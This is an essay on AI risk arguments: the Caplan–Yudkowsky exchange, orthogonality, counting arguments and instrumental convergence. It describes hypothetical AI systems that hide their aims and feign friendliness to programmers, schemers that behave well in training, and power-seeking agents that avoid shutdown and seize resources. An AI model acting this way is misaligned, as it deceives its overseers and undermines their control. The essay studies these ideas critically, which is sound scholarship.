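# Whether the Possibility of Dangerous AI Is Enough to Make It a Priority

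## The argument as Yudkowsky and Caplan put it in 2016

Unfriendly AI is highly capable artificial intelligence whose goals lead it to do things people would regard as seriously harmful. Since the early 2000s some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that such a system could threaten human survival, and that preventing it deserves money and talent ahead of many other problems. Their best-known argument starts from the claims that a very intelligent machine need not have good goals, that most goals give a machine reasons to acquire resources and resist interference, and that machines may come to far exceed people. Critics reply that these premises show only that AI could do harm, which is true of a great many things. The two sides disagree about what else must be shown before a possible danger deserves priority.

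In March 2016, the bloggers Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument and the main objection to it in a few pages. Caplan is an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI.

Caplan began the exchange on March 24 with a post on Econlib, an economics website. He listed five forces that had greatly benefited people so far: industrialisation, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration. Anyone with a morbid imagination can picture each of them ending in disaster, and for computers the disaster is unfriendly AI. Caplan thought that being able to imagine a disaster was no reason to act. "Probabilities are essential," he wrote, and he took the rarity of past disasters as evidence that the probabilities are low. He offered a bet to people who fear all five forces, and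 asked people who fear only one what makes it different from the others.

On March 29, Caplan published a reply by Yudkowsky (2016) under the title *So Far: Unfriendly AI Edition*. In it, Yudkowsky listed four statements and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan responded to each within a day.

### The four statements

Statement 1 is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. In Yudkowsky's version, intelligence can serve any "compact" goal (roughly, one with a short description), AIs are not automatically nice, and moral internalism is false. Yudkowsky explains the idea with a bribe in his encyclopedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis*. If aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips. A machine whose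 goal was to make paperclips could work out the same thing without the bribe.

Philosophers use the term "moral internalism" for several views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) defines the usual one as the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling at least some motivation to do it. Externalists disagree, because they think there could be an "amoralist" who judges correctly what is right and does not care. Yudkowsky argues against a stronger view, that what is right must motivate any being that understands it. If that were true, a machine clever enough to understand ethics would begin to behave well, and there would be much less to worry about.

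The usual kind of internalism does not rule out a dangerous machine. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung imagines a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist can accept that this is possible and conclude that the machine was not making a real moral judgement when it spoke, but the people would still be dead. Dung reports that about 41% of the specialists in a 2020 survey of philosophers accepted or leaned towards internalism. For few of them is that view a reason to expect a well-behaved machine.

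Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the rest of statement 1 too full of jargon to judge and assumed that its parts all meant roughly the same thing, but they differ somewhat. One possible clever machine with a bad goal would be enough to show that AIs are not automatically nice, whereas "any compact goal" covers a very wide range of goals. Caplan therefore granted the weaker claim without committing himself to the stronger one. This does little harm to Yudkowsky's argument, since the weaker claim is the one he repeats in his conclusion.

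Statement 2 is instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early published account of how one might come about. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system of a machine far more intelligent than people, and the machine starts converting first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The example is deliberately silly, and nobody expects this particular machine, but it shows how an AI could be dangerous without malice. As Yudkowsky puts it, the machine does not hate people, but they consist of atoms that it could use for paperclips. It would also have reason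 to improve itself, gain control of resources, persuade its programmers that it is friendly, and hide its real aims until it was nearly certain of winning. Caplan's full response to Statement 2 was "Agree."

Statement 3, rapid capability gain, is that AI may improve very fast, become far more capable than people, or both. Yudkowsky added that a deliberate effort might prevent this but would not remove the possibility. Caplan disagreed "at least in spirit". He doubted that fast progress was plausible, and he also objected to the wording. The second objection turned out to matter more for the argument as a whole.

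In statement 4, Yudkowsky concluded from the first three statements that unfriendly AI is "a critical problem-to-be-solved". His reasons were that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities) does not automatically turn out nice, "by default does things we regard as harmful", and will have routes to great intelligence and power. Caplan rejected this statement too. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is automatically nice, and proposed replacing statement 1 with a premise about the chance that AIs will be dangerous.

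Yudkowsky also gave four reasons, lettered A to D, why the problem might be hard to solve. Greater-than-human intelligence would strain ordinary machine-learning practice in ways that weaker systems don't, much as a rocket launch strains parts that would hold up in a bridge. Engineers may get only one attempt, as with a probe to Neptune that no one can reach once its antenna fails. If the design goes wrong, a powerful intelligence may search for holes in the safety measures, as a codebreaker searches for weaknesses in a code. And developers have strong incentives to make today's products work but weak ones to solve the harder problems that come later.

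### Can, will and should

Stripped of the examples, the argument runs like this, with the verb that matters in italics:

1. A highly intelligent AI *can* have almost any goal, so its goals need not be good.
2. An AI with a goal like maximising paperclips *will* seek resources, improve itself and hide its aims, and it *can* harm people without hating them.
3. AIs *can* gain capability very fast, or become far more capable than people, or both.
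4. Therefore people *should* treat unfriendly AI as a critical problem.

The "will" in line 2 is conditional. It describes what a paperclip maximizer would do if somebody built one, and leaves open whether anybody will build one or anything like it. Yudkowsky is explicit that statement 1 does not settle this. In the encyclopedia entry, he describes orthogonality as the claim that at least one agent of the relevant kind exists in the whole space of possible designs. He adds that this implies nothing about what human researchers will want to build.

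Line 3 is harder to classify because it combines a probability with a possibility. Yudkowsky wrote that "under scenarios seeming more plausible than not, there's the possibility" of rapid gain. Let S stand for the scenarios he has in mind and G for the rapid gain. "More plausible than not" suggests that P(S) is above one half, but "there's the possibility" means only that P(G given S), the chance of rapid gain if those scenarios hold, is above zero. Multiplying the two gives the chance that both S and G come about. If P(G given S) is 90%, that chance is above 45%. If P(G given S) is one in a thousand, we know only that the chance of both is above one in two thousand. Yudkowsky's sentence is true in either case. Caplan complained that, if the wording is taken literally, there is a "possibility" of Yudkowsky's scenarios in every scenario. He asked for an unconditional probability with a time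 frame, the kind of forecast that the psychologist Philip Tetlock recommends.

Only statement 4 contains an unconditional "will", in the clause that AGI by default does things people regard as harmful. Much then depends on what "by default" means. Writers on AI sometimes use it to mean what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent harm, and sometimes to mean "very probably". A default outcome in the first sense can be improbable. The default outcome of running a bath is a flooded bathroom, but floods are rare because people turn off the tap. Yudkowsky mainly means the first, since he writes of what follows if "we stay on the present track and nothing else changes". He describes that default as the destruction of everything in our "future light cone", which is every place that anything leaving Earth could ever reach. Yet he thought there was still a fair chance that things go well,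 writing that a good outcome "wouldn't be extremely surprising", though he would have to learn some new fact to expect one.

The step to "should" also needs further premises. A problem can be real, and even likely, without deserving resources ahead of other problems. Its priority also depends on how bad the outcome would be, what people can do about it and what else they could do with the same resources. In using the word "critical", Yudkowsky treats these matters as settled. His description of the stakes partly settles how bad the outcome would be, and reasons A to D bear on how much work a solution would take, but none of this is in premises 1 to 3.

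### Possibility and probability

A person who calls something possible may mean that it is logically possible or that it is possible for all they know, and neither means that it is likely. Suppose a commuter on a train wonders whether the stove at home is still on. This is logically possible because the idea contains no contradiction. That is a very weak standard, and even a far-fetched idea can meet it, such as a burglar having broken in to use the stove. It is also possible for all the commuter knows, which is a slightly stronger claim. The commuter cooked breakfast, doesn't remember turning the stove off, and knows nothing that rules out its being on. If someone standing in the kitchen called to say the stove was off, the commuter would know something that ruled it out, but it would still be logically possible.

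If the commuter has left the stove on twice in the last thousand mornings, the chance today is around one in 500. The commuter can use that probability, along with the damage a fire would do and the nuisance of going back, to decide whether to get off at the next station. Knowing only that the stove could be on doesn't help with the decision, because that is equally true whether the chance is one in two or one in a billion.

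Sasha Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, applies this distinction to statement 1. Cooper separates the claim that high intelligence can in theory go with almost any motivation from the claim that there is a substantial chance of AI being unfriendly, and argues that the case for the theoretical claim has almost no bearing on the other. The theoretical claim can itself mean either that nobody knows of a law tying intelligence to motivation or that no such law exists. Asserting that no such law exists is bolder, since any law of physics would have looked like a wild guess long before its discovery.

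A reader commenting on Cooper's post applied the same point to Yudkowsky's four statements. The reader wrote that they show AI systems will not necessarily be aligned, meaning that their goals need not match what people intend. But the statements are compatible with alignment being easy and with developers obviously attempting it, since developers do not want to die either. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky goes straight on to discuss why the problem might be hard, and the first conceded having missed that. Both had a point. Yudkowsky argues about difficulty in reasons A to D, so anyone who wants to derive a probability from his post has to consider those reasons as well as the numbered premises.

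Yudkowsky did not defend the language of possibility. On March 30, he wrote in a comment under Caplan's reply that the two had no need to quibble, because "possibility" doesn't mean anything and only probabilities matter. This cleared up the most obvious misunderstanding between them, but Yudkowsky still did not give the forecast Caplan had asked for. He refused to name a year for the arrival of AGI and claimed that nobody else had good knowledge of it either. When pressed to infer a forecast from his own behaviour, he said he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years, or roughly 2024 to 2056, and warned that part of this range merely reflected how little he could do in under eight years. He was much firmer about what would happen after a certain kind of AI arrived. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if an AI passed for human in an unrestricted hour-long test and life as we know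 it was still going on two years later. An overall probability of disaster by a given date would require multiplying the probability of disaster after such an AI arrives by the chance of it arriving in time, which he declined to give.

Yudkowsky and Caplan came closest to putting a figure on their disagreement when they made a bet. Under terms that Caplan (2017) published the following January, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by January 1, 2030. A pessimist who cared only about the money would break even if the chance of doom was 50%, ignoring interest, or about 35% if money earns 2% a year above inflation. But Yudkowsky commented that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view on his part. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he was joking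 about using Caplan's luck to help the world survive. Caplan regarded the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

Ten years after the exchange, Caplan still scoffs at the idea of AI causing human extinction. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) repeats that view and reports a second bet with the same deadline, $250 now against $500 later. He grants in the same post that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

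People who agree that only probabilities matter can still disagree about which probabilities the premises support, or about how high a probability has to be before the problem deserves priority. In a comment under Caplan's reply, a reader who signed as mjgeddes gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements even odds and multiplied them together to get about 6%. The multiplication is sound only if each figure is the chance of that statement being true given that the earlier ones are, and the even odds were little more than guesses. The reader then concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about, which was a stranger step. Yudkowsky could have accepted the 6% and drawn the opposite conclusion, since most people would worry about a 6% chance of their plane crashing.

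## What orthogonality shows about an AI's goals

The first of Yudkowsky's four statements had been argued before 2016. Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, and Armstrong (2013) defended it at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and both wanted to refute the comforting idea that a machine clever enough to outthink people would therefore be good. Armstrong found this idea surprisingly common. One version comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent is logically committed to respecting other agents' freedom and well-being. If Gewirth is right, a machine that reasons well enough should end up respecting people's rights, whatever its makers intended.

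### Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Much of the thesis follows from these definitions, because skill at finding means can serve almost any end. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to any future pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man cares about all his other future pains, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and a machine's power would come from planning.

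Bostrom also warns against picturing an AI as a strange kind of person. Compared with the full range of possible minds, human minds are all very similar, even those of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Even an intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury or offspring. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

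David Hume held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire, which gives orthogonality some support. On that view, no amount of learning about right and wrong would give a machine a motive it lacked. Bostrom accepts this support but doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, a machine might have desires strong enough to override them, or become very intelligent without forming those beliefs.

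Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. A machine that wants to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent. He sets such cases aside and considers AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeking agent, which works equally well whatever its designer chooses to reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine asking an agent like it to design a machine that could exist and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent machine could have a certain goal has to believe that this designer would fail, and that a determined human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources.

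For machines of roughly human ability, Armstrong points to the variety of people, who include saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. If even one person has ever had a goal, somebody could presumably build an AI that shares it. For more capable machines, he gave two further arguments in a 2012 draft, *General purpose intelligence*. The first is that if every superintelligent machine ended up with the same morality, this would have to happen even when its builders were doing everything they could to prevent it. The second uses an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that only answers questions. An ordinary AI with any goal could list possible actions, ask the oracle what each would lead to, and choose the best one for its goal. Together, the two would act as a superintelligence with that goal.

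These are good arguments for a claim about what is possible, though Armstrong concedes that they don't prove the thesis for machines people could actually build. Neither he nor Bostrom presents the thesis as a forecast. Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build. He also lists ways to predict a superintelligent machine's behaviour, such as knowing who will build it and what goals they want it to have. Armstrong considers the thesis's relevance for designers "mainly limited to a warning".

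### Cooper's three readings

Sasha Cooper's 2022 post separated two claims, that bad goals are possible and that there is a substantial chance of them. Cooper also found people reading a third, stronger claim into the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so you can't infer anything about a machine's goals from how intelligent it is. People who hold this view often add that only a tiny fraction of all possible goals is compatible with human survival, and conclude that a superintelligent AI will almost certainly have bad goals.

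The independence of intelligence and goals isn't enough to make disaster nearly certain. If the two are independent and developers manage to give 99% of their less intelligent machines acceptable goals, then 99% of their highly intelligent machines will have acceptable goals too. To conclude that disaster is nearly certain, one must also assume that a machine's goals are something like a random draw from all possible goals.

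Cooper thinks the wording of the original papers makes it easy to mistake the weak claim for the strong ones. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, but many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong first writes that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any goal, and then that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals. Cooper thinks Armstrong meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to mean that all combinations are about equally likely.

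Cooper found later writers who seem to have read it that way. David Denkenberger and three co-authors described the goals of a superintelligent AI as "essentially arbitrary" and cited Bostrom. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that such an AI's aims would almost certainly differ from humanity's. His is the least clear case, because he was describing a scenario he associated with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Cooper couldn't remember whether Bostrom makes the claim there. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, at least gave an argument. He asked why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason to think so, which puts the burden of proof on people who expect good goals.

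Cooper ran two small polls to find out how common the confusion was among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. In the first, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. But someone pointed out that "no relationship" could also mean that neither strictly implies the other, which is the weak claim. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 people chose options describing theoretical possibility. But an early commenter had called the statistical reading clearly false, which may have put people off choosing it. Cooper guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis believe the independence version. The polls had too few answers, and their results differed too much, to narrow that range.

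### Counting goals

People who argue that an AI's goals will probably be bad, and not just that they could be, often reason that most possible goals are bad.

Suppose an AI could end up with any of 1,000 goals, 10 of which would be acceptable to people. If all the goals are equally likely, the chance of a bad one is 990 in 1,000, or 99%. Now suppose training makes each acceptable goal 10,000 times more likely than each bad one. If each bad goal has a weight of 1, the bad goals weigh 990 in total and the acceptable ones 100,000, so the chance of a bad goal is 990 divided by 100,990, or about 1%. Orthogonality is true in both cases, because all 1,000 goals remain possible. The chance of a bad goal is lower in the second case only because training favours the acceptable goals so strongly.

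The proportion of acceptable goals still matters, because it determines how strongly training must favour them. If 10 goals in 1,000 are acceptable, training must make each of them 99 times as likely as each unacceptable goal just for a good outcome to be as likely as a bad one. If only 10 in a billion are acceptable, the ratio must be about 100 million to 1. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) uses an example from arithmetic to show that training can favour one result over another at least that strongly.

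Belrose and Pope mainly criticize a counting argument about "schemers", AIs that behave well during training so that they can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith had described the argument in a report on scheming. An honest AI needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any goal, so there are "more" schemers for training to find. Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a neural network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, and nearly all the functions that get the 992 examples right get most of the others wrong. By this reasoning, the network should have failed on new problems, yet networks like this do learn to add. Networks can also implement the bad solutions. When another team deliberately looked for networks that did almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance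 on new data, it found plenty.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The addition example doesn't justify so low an estimate. It shows that counting alone is a bad way to predict what training produces, which refutes an argument for danger but isn't evidence of safety. For that, they would need to show that training favours harmless goals as strongly as it favours correct sums. They give a few brief reasons to think training disfavours schemers and leave the details for a later post.

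Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment under the post that a sensible count would not predict failure at addition. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's internal numbers than complicated ones do, so they should get more weight. He argued that goals are different because a capable schemer with any goal has a reason to give the right answers in training, so those answers can't rule its goal out. Byrnes accepted that counting would provide negligible evidence of doom if such scheming were not realistic.

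A small experiment gives both sides some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place in training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is a simple case of misalignment in an agent that had done well throughout training. But another commenter under Belrose and Pope's post pointed out that putting the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Countless other strange goals would have fitted the new training data, and the agent didn't learn any of them. But the fix depended on somebody noticing the problem.

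Counting also has a problem unrelated to neural networks, because the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and you want to know how likely a random line across the circle is to be longer than a side of the triangle. If you choose the line's two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle, the answer is 1/4. The answers differ because each method gives equal weight to a different set of options.

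The same thing can happen with the 1,000 goals. If someone divides each of the 10 acceptable goals into 99 variants and leaves the bad ones whole, there are 990 of each, and the chance of a bad goal falls from 99% to 50% even though nothing about the AI has changed.

A commenter objected that friendly goals will be a tiny share of all possible goals on almost any reasonable way of dividing them up. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* answers that only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that produces harmless AIs as reliably. The paper accepts that counting provides some evidence, but holds that it should carry less weight the less it resembles the way people train AI. That rule seems about right to me for any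 count, but there is no agreed way to measure the resemblance here.

Other reasons to expect bad goals don't depend on counting. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a rough shortcut which works on most of the training examples can be simpler than the solution people want. Training could therefore produce the shortcut even if aligned behaviour were the only perfect fit to the data. Bostrom made a related point in 2012, writing that it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with human-like values. If these arguments are right, training might favour bad goals over good ones, and the chance of a bad goal in the example would be above 99%. The arguments are about how people build AI, so experiments on training can test them.

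Some critics think the case for near-certain disaster is only a counting argument. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares it to the creationist claim that evolution could never have found working proteins because nearly all possible proteins are useless. But evolution doesn't draw proteins at random, and working proteins tend to resemble each other. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human-produced data rather than drawing minds at random.

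The comparison works against anyone who treats an AI's goals as a random draw, but some of the arguments Gyges criticises don't do that. In the encyclopedia entry, Yudkowsky imagines all the minds that a million bits could describe, and notes that a claim of the form "some mind has this property" has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 chances to be true. That is a fair argument that a certain kind of mind could exist, and Yudkowsky doesn't use it there to estimate what people will build. His reasons A to D from 2016, such as having only one attempt, don't depend on counting possible minds. Another critical post, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objects that the case he and Nate Soares later made for AIs having alien preferences relies on an analogy with evolution and offers no theory that data could test.

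Armstrong anticipated much of this dispute in his draft. He expected the thesis to matter less as people learned more about how AI would work. Shortly before the first such machines arrived, he thought, an AI could still have any goal in theory, but it would most likely have either the goals its designers wanted or goals that resulted from some specific mistake.

### Whether a superintelligent AI would discover morality

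Moral realists believe that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, a machine far better than people at discovering truths might discover moral ones too. According to Dung, about 65% of the specialists in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards realism. The philosopher's challenge to orthogonality adds moral internalism, on which the machine would also be motivated to do what it knows is right. Dung argued that internalists can deny that an indifferent machine has made a real moral judgement. Another reply, from Bostrom, is that even if fully understanding morality would motivate anyone, a machine might lack what it takes to understand it fully and still be an excellent planner.

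The philosopher Peter Railton's version of the challenge doesn't depend on internalism. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may be so closely linked that a very intelligent system would normally learn both. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, and they similarly expect a superintelligent machine to be able to question its goals.

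Dung replies that being able to question a goal is different from wanting to change it. A machine that wants only paperclips could write excellent ethics papers and still have no reason to adopt a new goal, since doing so would usually mean fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky makes the same point by imagining that Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die.

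The paperclip example is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence guarantees goodness. It is less effective against Railton because it assumes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and Railton's argument is about how likely training is to produce such a machine. Dung acknowledges that Railton's view is, strictly speaking, compatible with orthogonality. In the example with 1,000 goals, Railton's claim would be that learning itself makes the acceptable ones more likely.

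People sometimes rethink what they live for, which might suggest that machines would too. Dung suggests that the real final goals of human beings may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers put a cause above their drive for food. His evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify, is stronger. Developers can train a system to be very good at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles endlessly because doing so earned points. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of difficult real-world skills whatever reward it was trained on. If it couldn't, intelligence would put some limits on goals.

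*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that there are limits on which goals an intelligent system can have, and calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic". Animals evolved to learn what they need to survive and flourish, so their intelligence is tied to their values. But an AI doesn't have to share that history, as Bostrom pointed out by comparing AIs to aliens. Even if intelligence always came with a concern for one's own survival, that would do little to make an AI safe for others.

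A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that a machine might be able to improve itself beyond a certain point only if it is good at philosophy, and that being good at philosophy might lead every such machine to the same goal. Armstrong answered that he was trying to show that this was very unlikely, not impossible. The commenter thought even "very unlikely" was too strong, given how little anyone knows about what philosophical ability is.

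### The reason for confidence that orthogonality removes

Yudkowsky draws two practical lessons from the thesis. People can build a nice AI, but they can also fail, and then the AI will not decide to be nice on its own. The thesis is therefore not pessimistic in itself, since it allows for a machine that cares about people as well as for a paperclip maximizer. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis with similar care, saying that high intelligence "doesn't guarantee" that a system will value human welfare or anything else in particular.

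How much the orthogonality thesis should worry someone depends on why they thought AI would be safe. If they were 99% sure because they believed intelligence brings goodness, the thesis removes their reason, and they need another one to stay that confident. But someone who was just as sure because developers will train AI to have good goals, and check that it does, can accept the thesis without changing their estimate. Changing that person's mind would require showing that the training or the checks are likely to fail.

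## What instrumental convergence shows about an AI's behaviour

Orthogonality leaves open which goals an AI will have. The instrumental convergence thesis might make that matter less. If nearly every goal gave a machine reason to resist shutdown and take resources from people, we could predict danger without knowing its goal. Caplan accepted the thesis in 2016 without elaborating. Philosophers who have since examined it more closely think it conflates several claims, some of which are much easier to defend than others.

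The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that we should expect an advanced AI to try to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goals are. Nick Bostrom set out the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012 with a similar list and added better technology. A machine is less likely to achieve its goal if it stops existing or if somebody gives it a different goal to work towards. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that such a machine might also see people as a threat.

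### From useful means to catastrophe

In Bostrom's wording, certain means would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that "implying". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims, which we can call usefulness, pursuit and catastrophic pursuit:

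- Usefulness: some means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses money as an example. It would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that something would serve one of an agent's goals therefore doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, because its other goals may conflict. It is harder still to show that an agent would pursue something to a catastrophic degree. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world.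 To show that AIs would try, you need to show that they would want that much power and would care very little about what happened to everyone else.

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, gives another reason to doubt that an AI would pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would probably help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. People often say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power. This could mean that having power would be useful to the AI, or that trying to get it would be worth the effort and the risk of failure, and we can predict what the AI will do only from the second.

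Some people reply that seeking power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent machine. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the machine's desires. This is only partly right, because how much an agent minds losing a year depends on its desires, but how long a task takes and how likely it is to fail depend mostly on its abilities. So a very capable machine could have less reason than Gallow does to give up on becoming a billionaire.

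A more capable machine could still have scruples about robbing a bank, though. A paperclip maximizer would rob it because it cares about nothing except paperclips, but a machine that also cared about people might not. Whether a machine pursues instrumental goals in catastrophic ways therefore depends on what else it wants. Joe Carlsmith allows for this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he predicts incentives to seek power in AIs that already have problematic objectives.

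An AI would have to be severely misaligned to pursue its goals to the point of catastrophe. It would have to give far too little weight to people losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this loss. As Thorstad points out, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but not in this way. He doubts that training will produce such extreme errors in systems that understand human morality. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood the problem with the plan, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting on its own.

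### A theorem about keeping options open

Several researchers have tried to prove the thesis mathematically. The best-known proof is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite number of states, which are the situations an agent can be in. In each state, the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now is worth 8.1. An optimal agent chooses the actions that give it the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

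The paper's main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can enter a left-hand room, a right-hand room or a shutdown state. It can't leave any of these, but it can move around inside the rooms. Each room has an entrance, an upper state and a lower state. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in the upper or the lower state indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay only in the lower state, and if it visits the upper one, it must return to the lower one at the next step.

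Going right seems to give the agent the most options and shutdown the fewest. Turner and colleagues measure this by defining power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the reward for being in that state, and V(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from there onwards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by probability. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

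Suppose that the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state, the agent gets the same reward, r, at every step, so V is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r and multiplying by the fraction gives r, which is 1/2 on average. From the lower state of the right-hand room, the agent can either stay or move to the upper state for good. The same calculation gives the larger of the two states' rewards, which is 2/3 on average. The average for the lower state of the left-hand room is between these two values, and is close to 7/12 if γ is close to 1.

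These numbers depend on which goals we think the agent might have. If we knew that its only reward came from being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore define what it means for one option to beat another for "most" goals without assuming how probable each goal is. They take a reward function and list every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. One option beats another for most reward functions if, whichever reward function they start with, at least as many arrangements favour the first option as favour the second.

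There are eight reward functions that give 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, one for each state. Going left is best under three of them, going right under three, and shutting down under one. The last puts the reward in the starting state, so it makes no difference where the agent goes next.

The proof works by swapping rewards. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one, because the agent can do everything there that it can do on the left, and can also stay in the upper state. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes going right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions make going right better as make going left better.

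Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, a state with more options in this sense gives an agent at least as much power as a state with fewer. They also prove that keeping more options open is usually optimal when the choice has the right structure, as it does with the two rooms. They prove a more widely applicable result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such agents tend not to settle in any one particular state, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which they could never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being eaten by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Under most reward functions, the agent therefore does better by staying alive, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's scoring system.

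These results apply to optimal agents in finite environments that they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but don't prove it. They conjecture that agents that value future rewards almost as much as immediate ones (γ close to 1) will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

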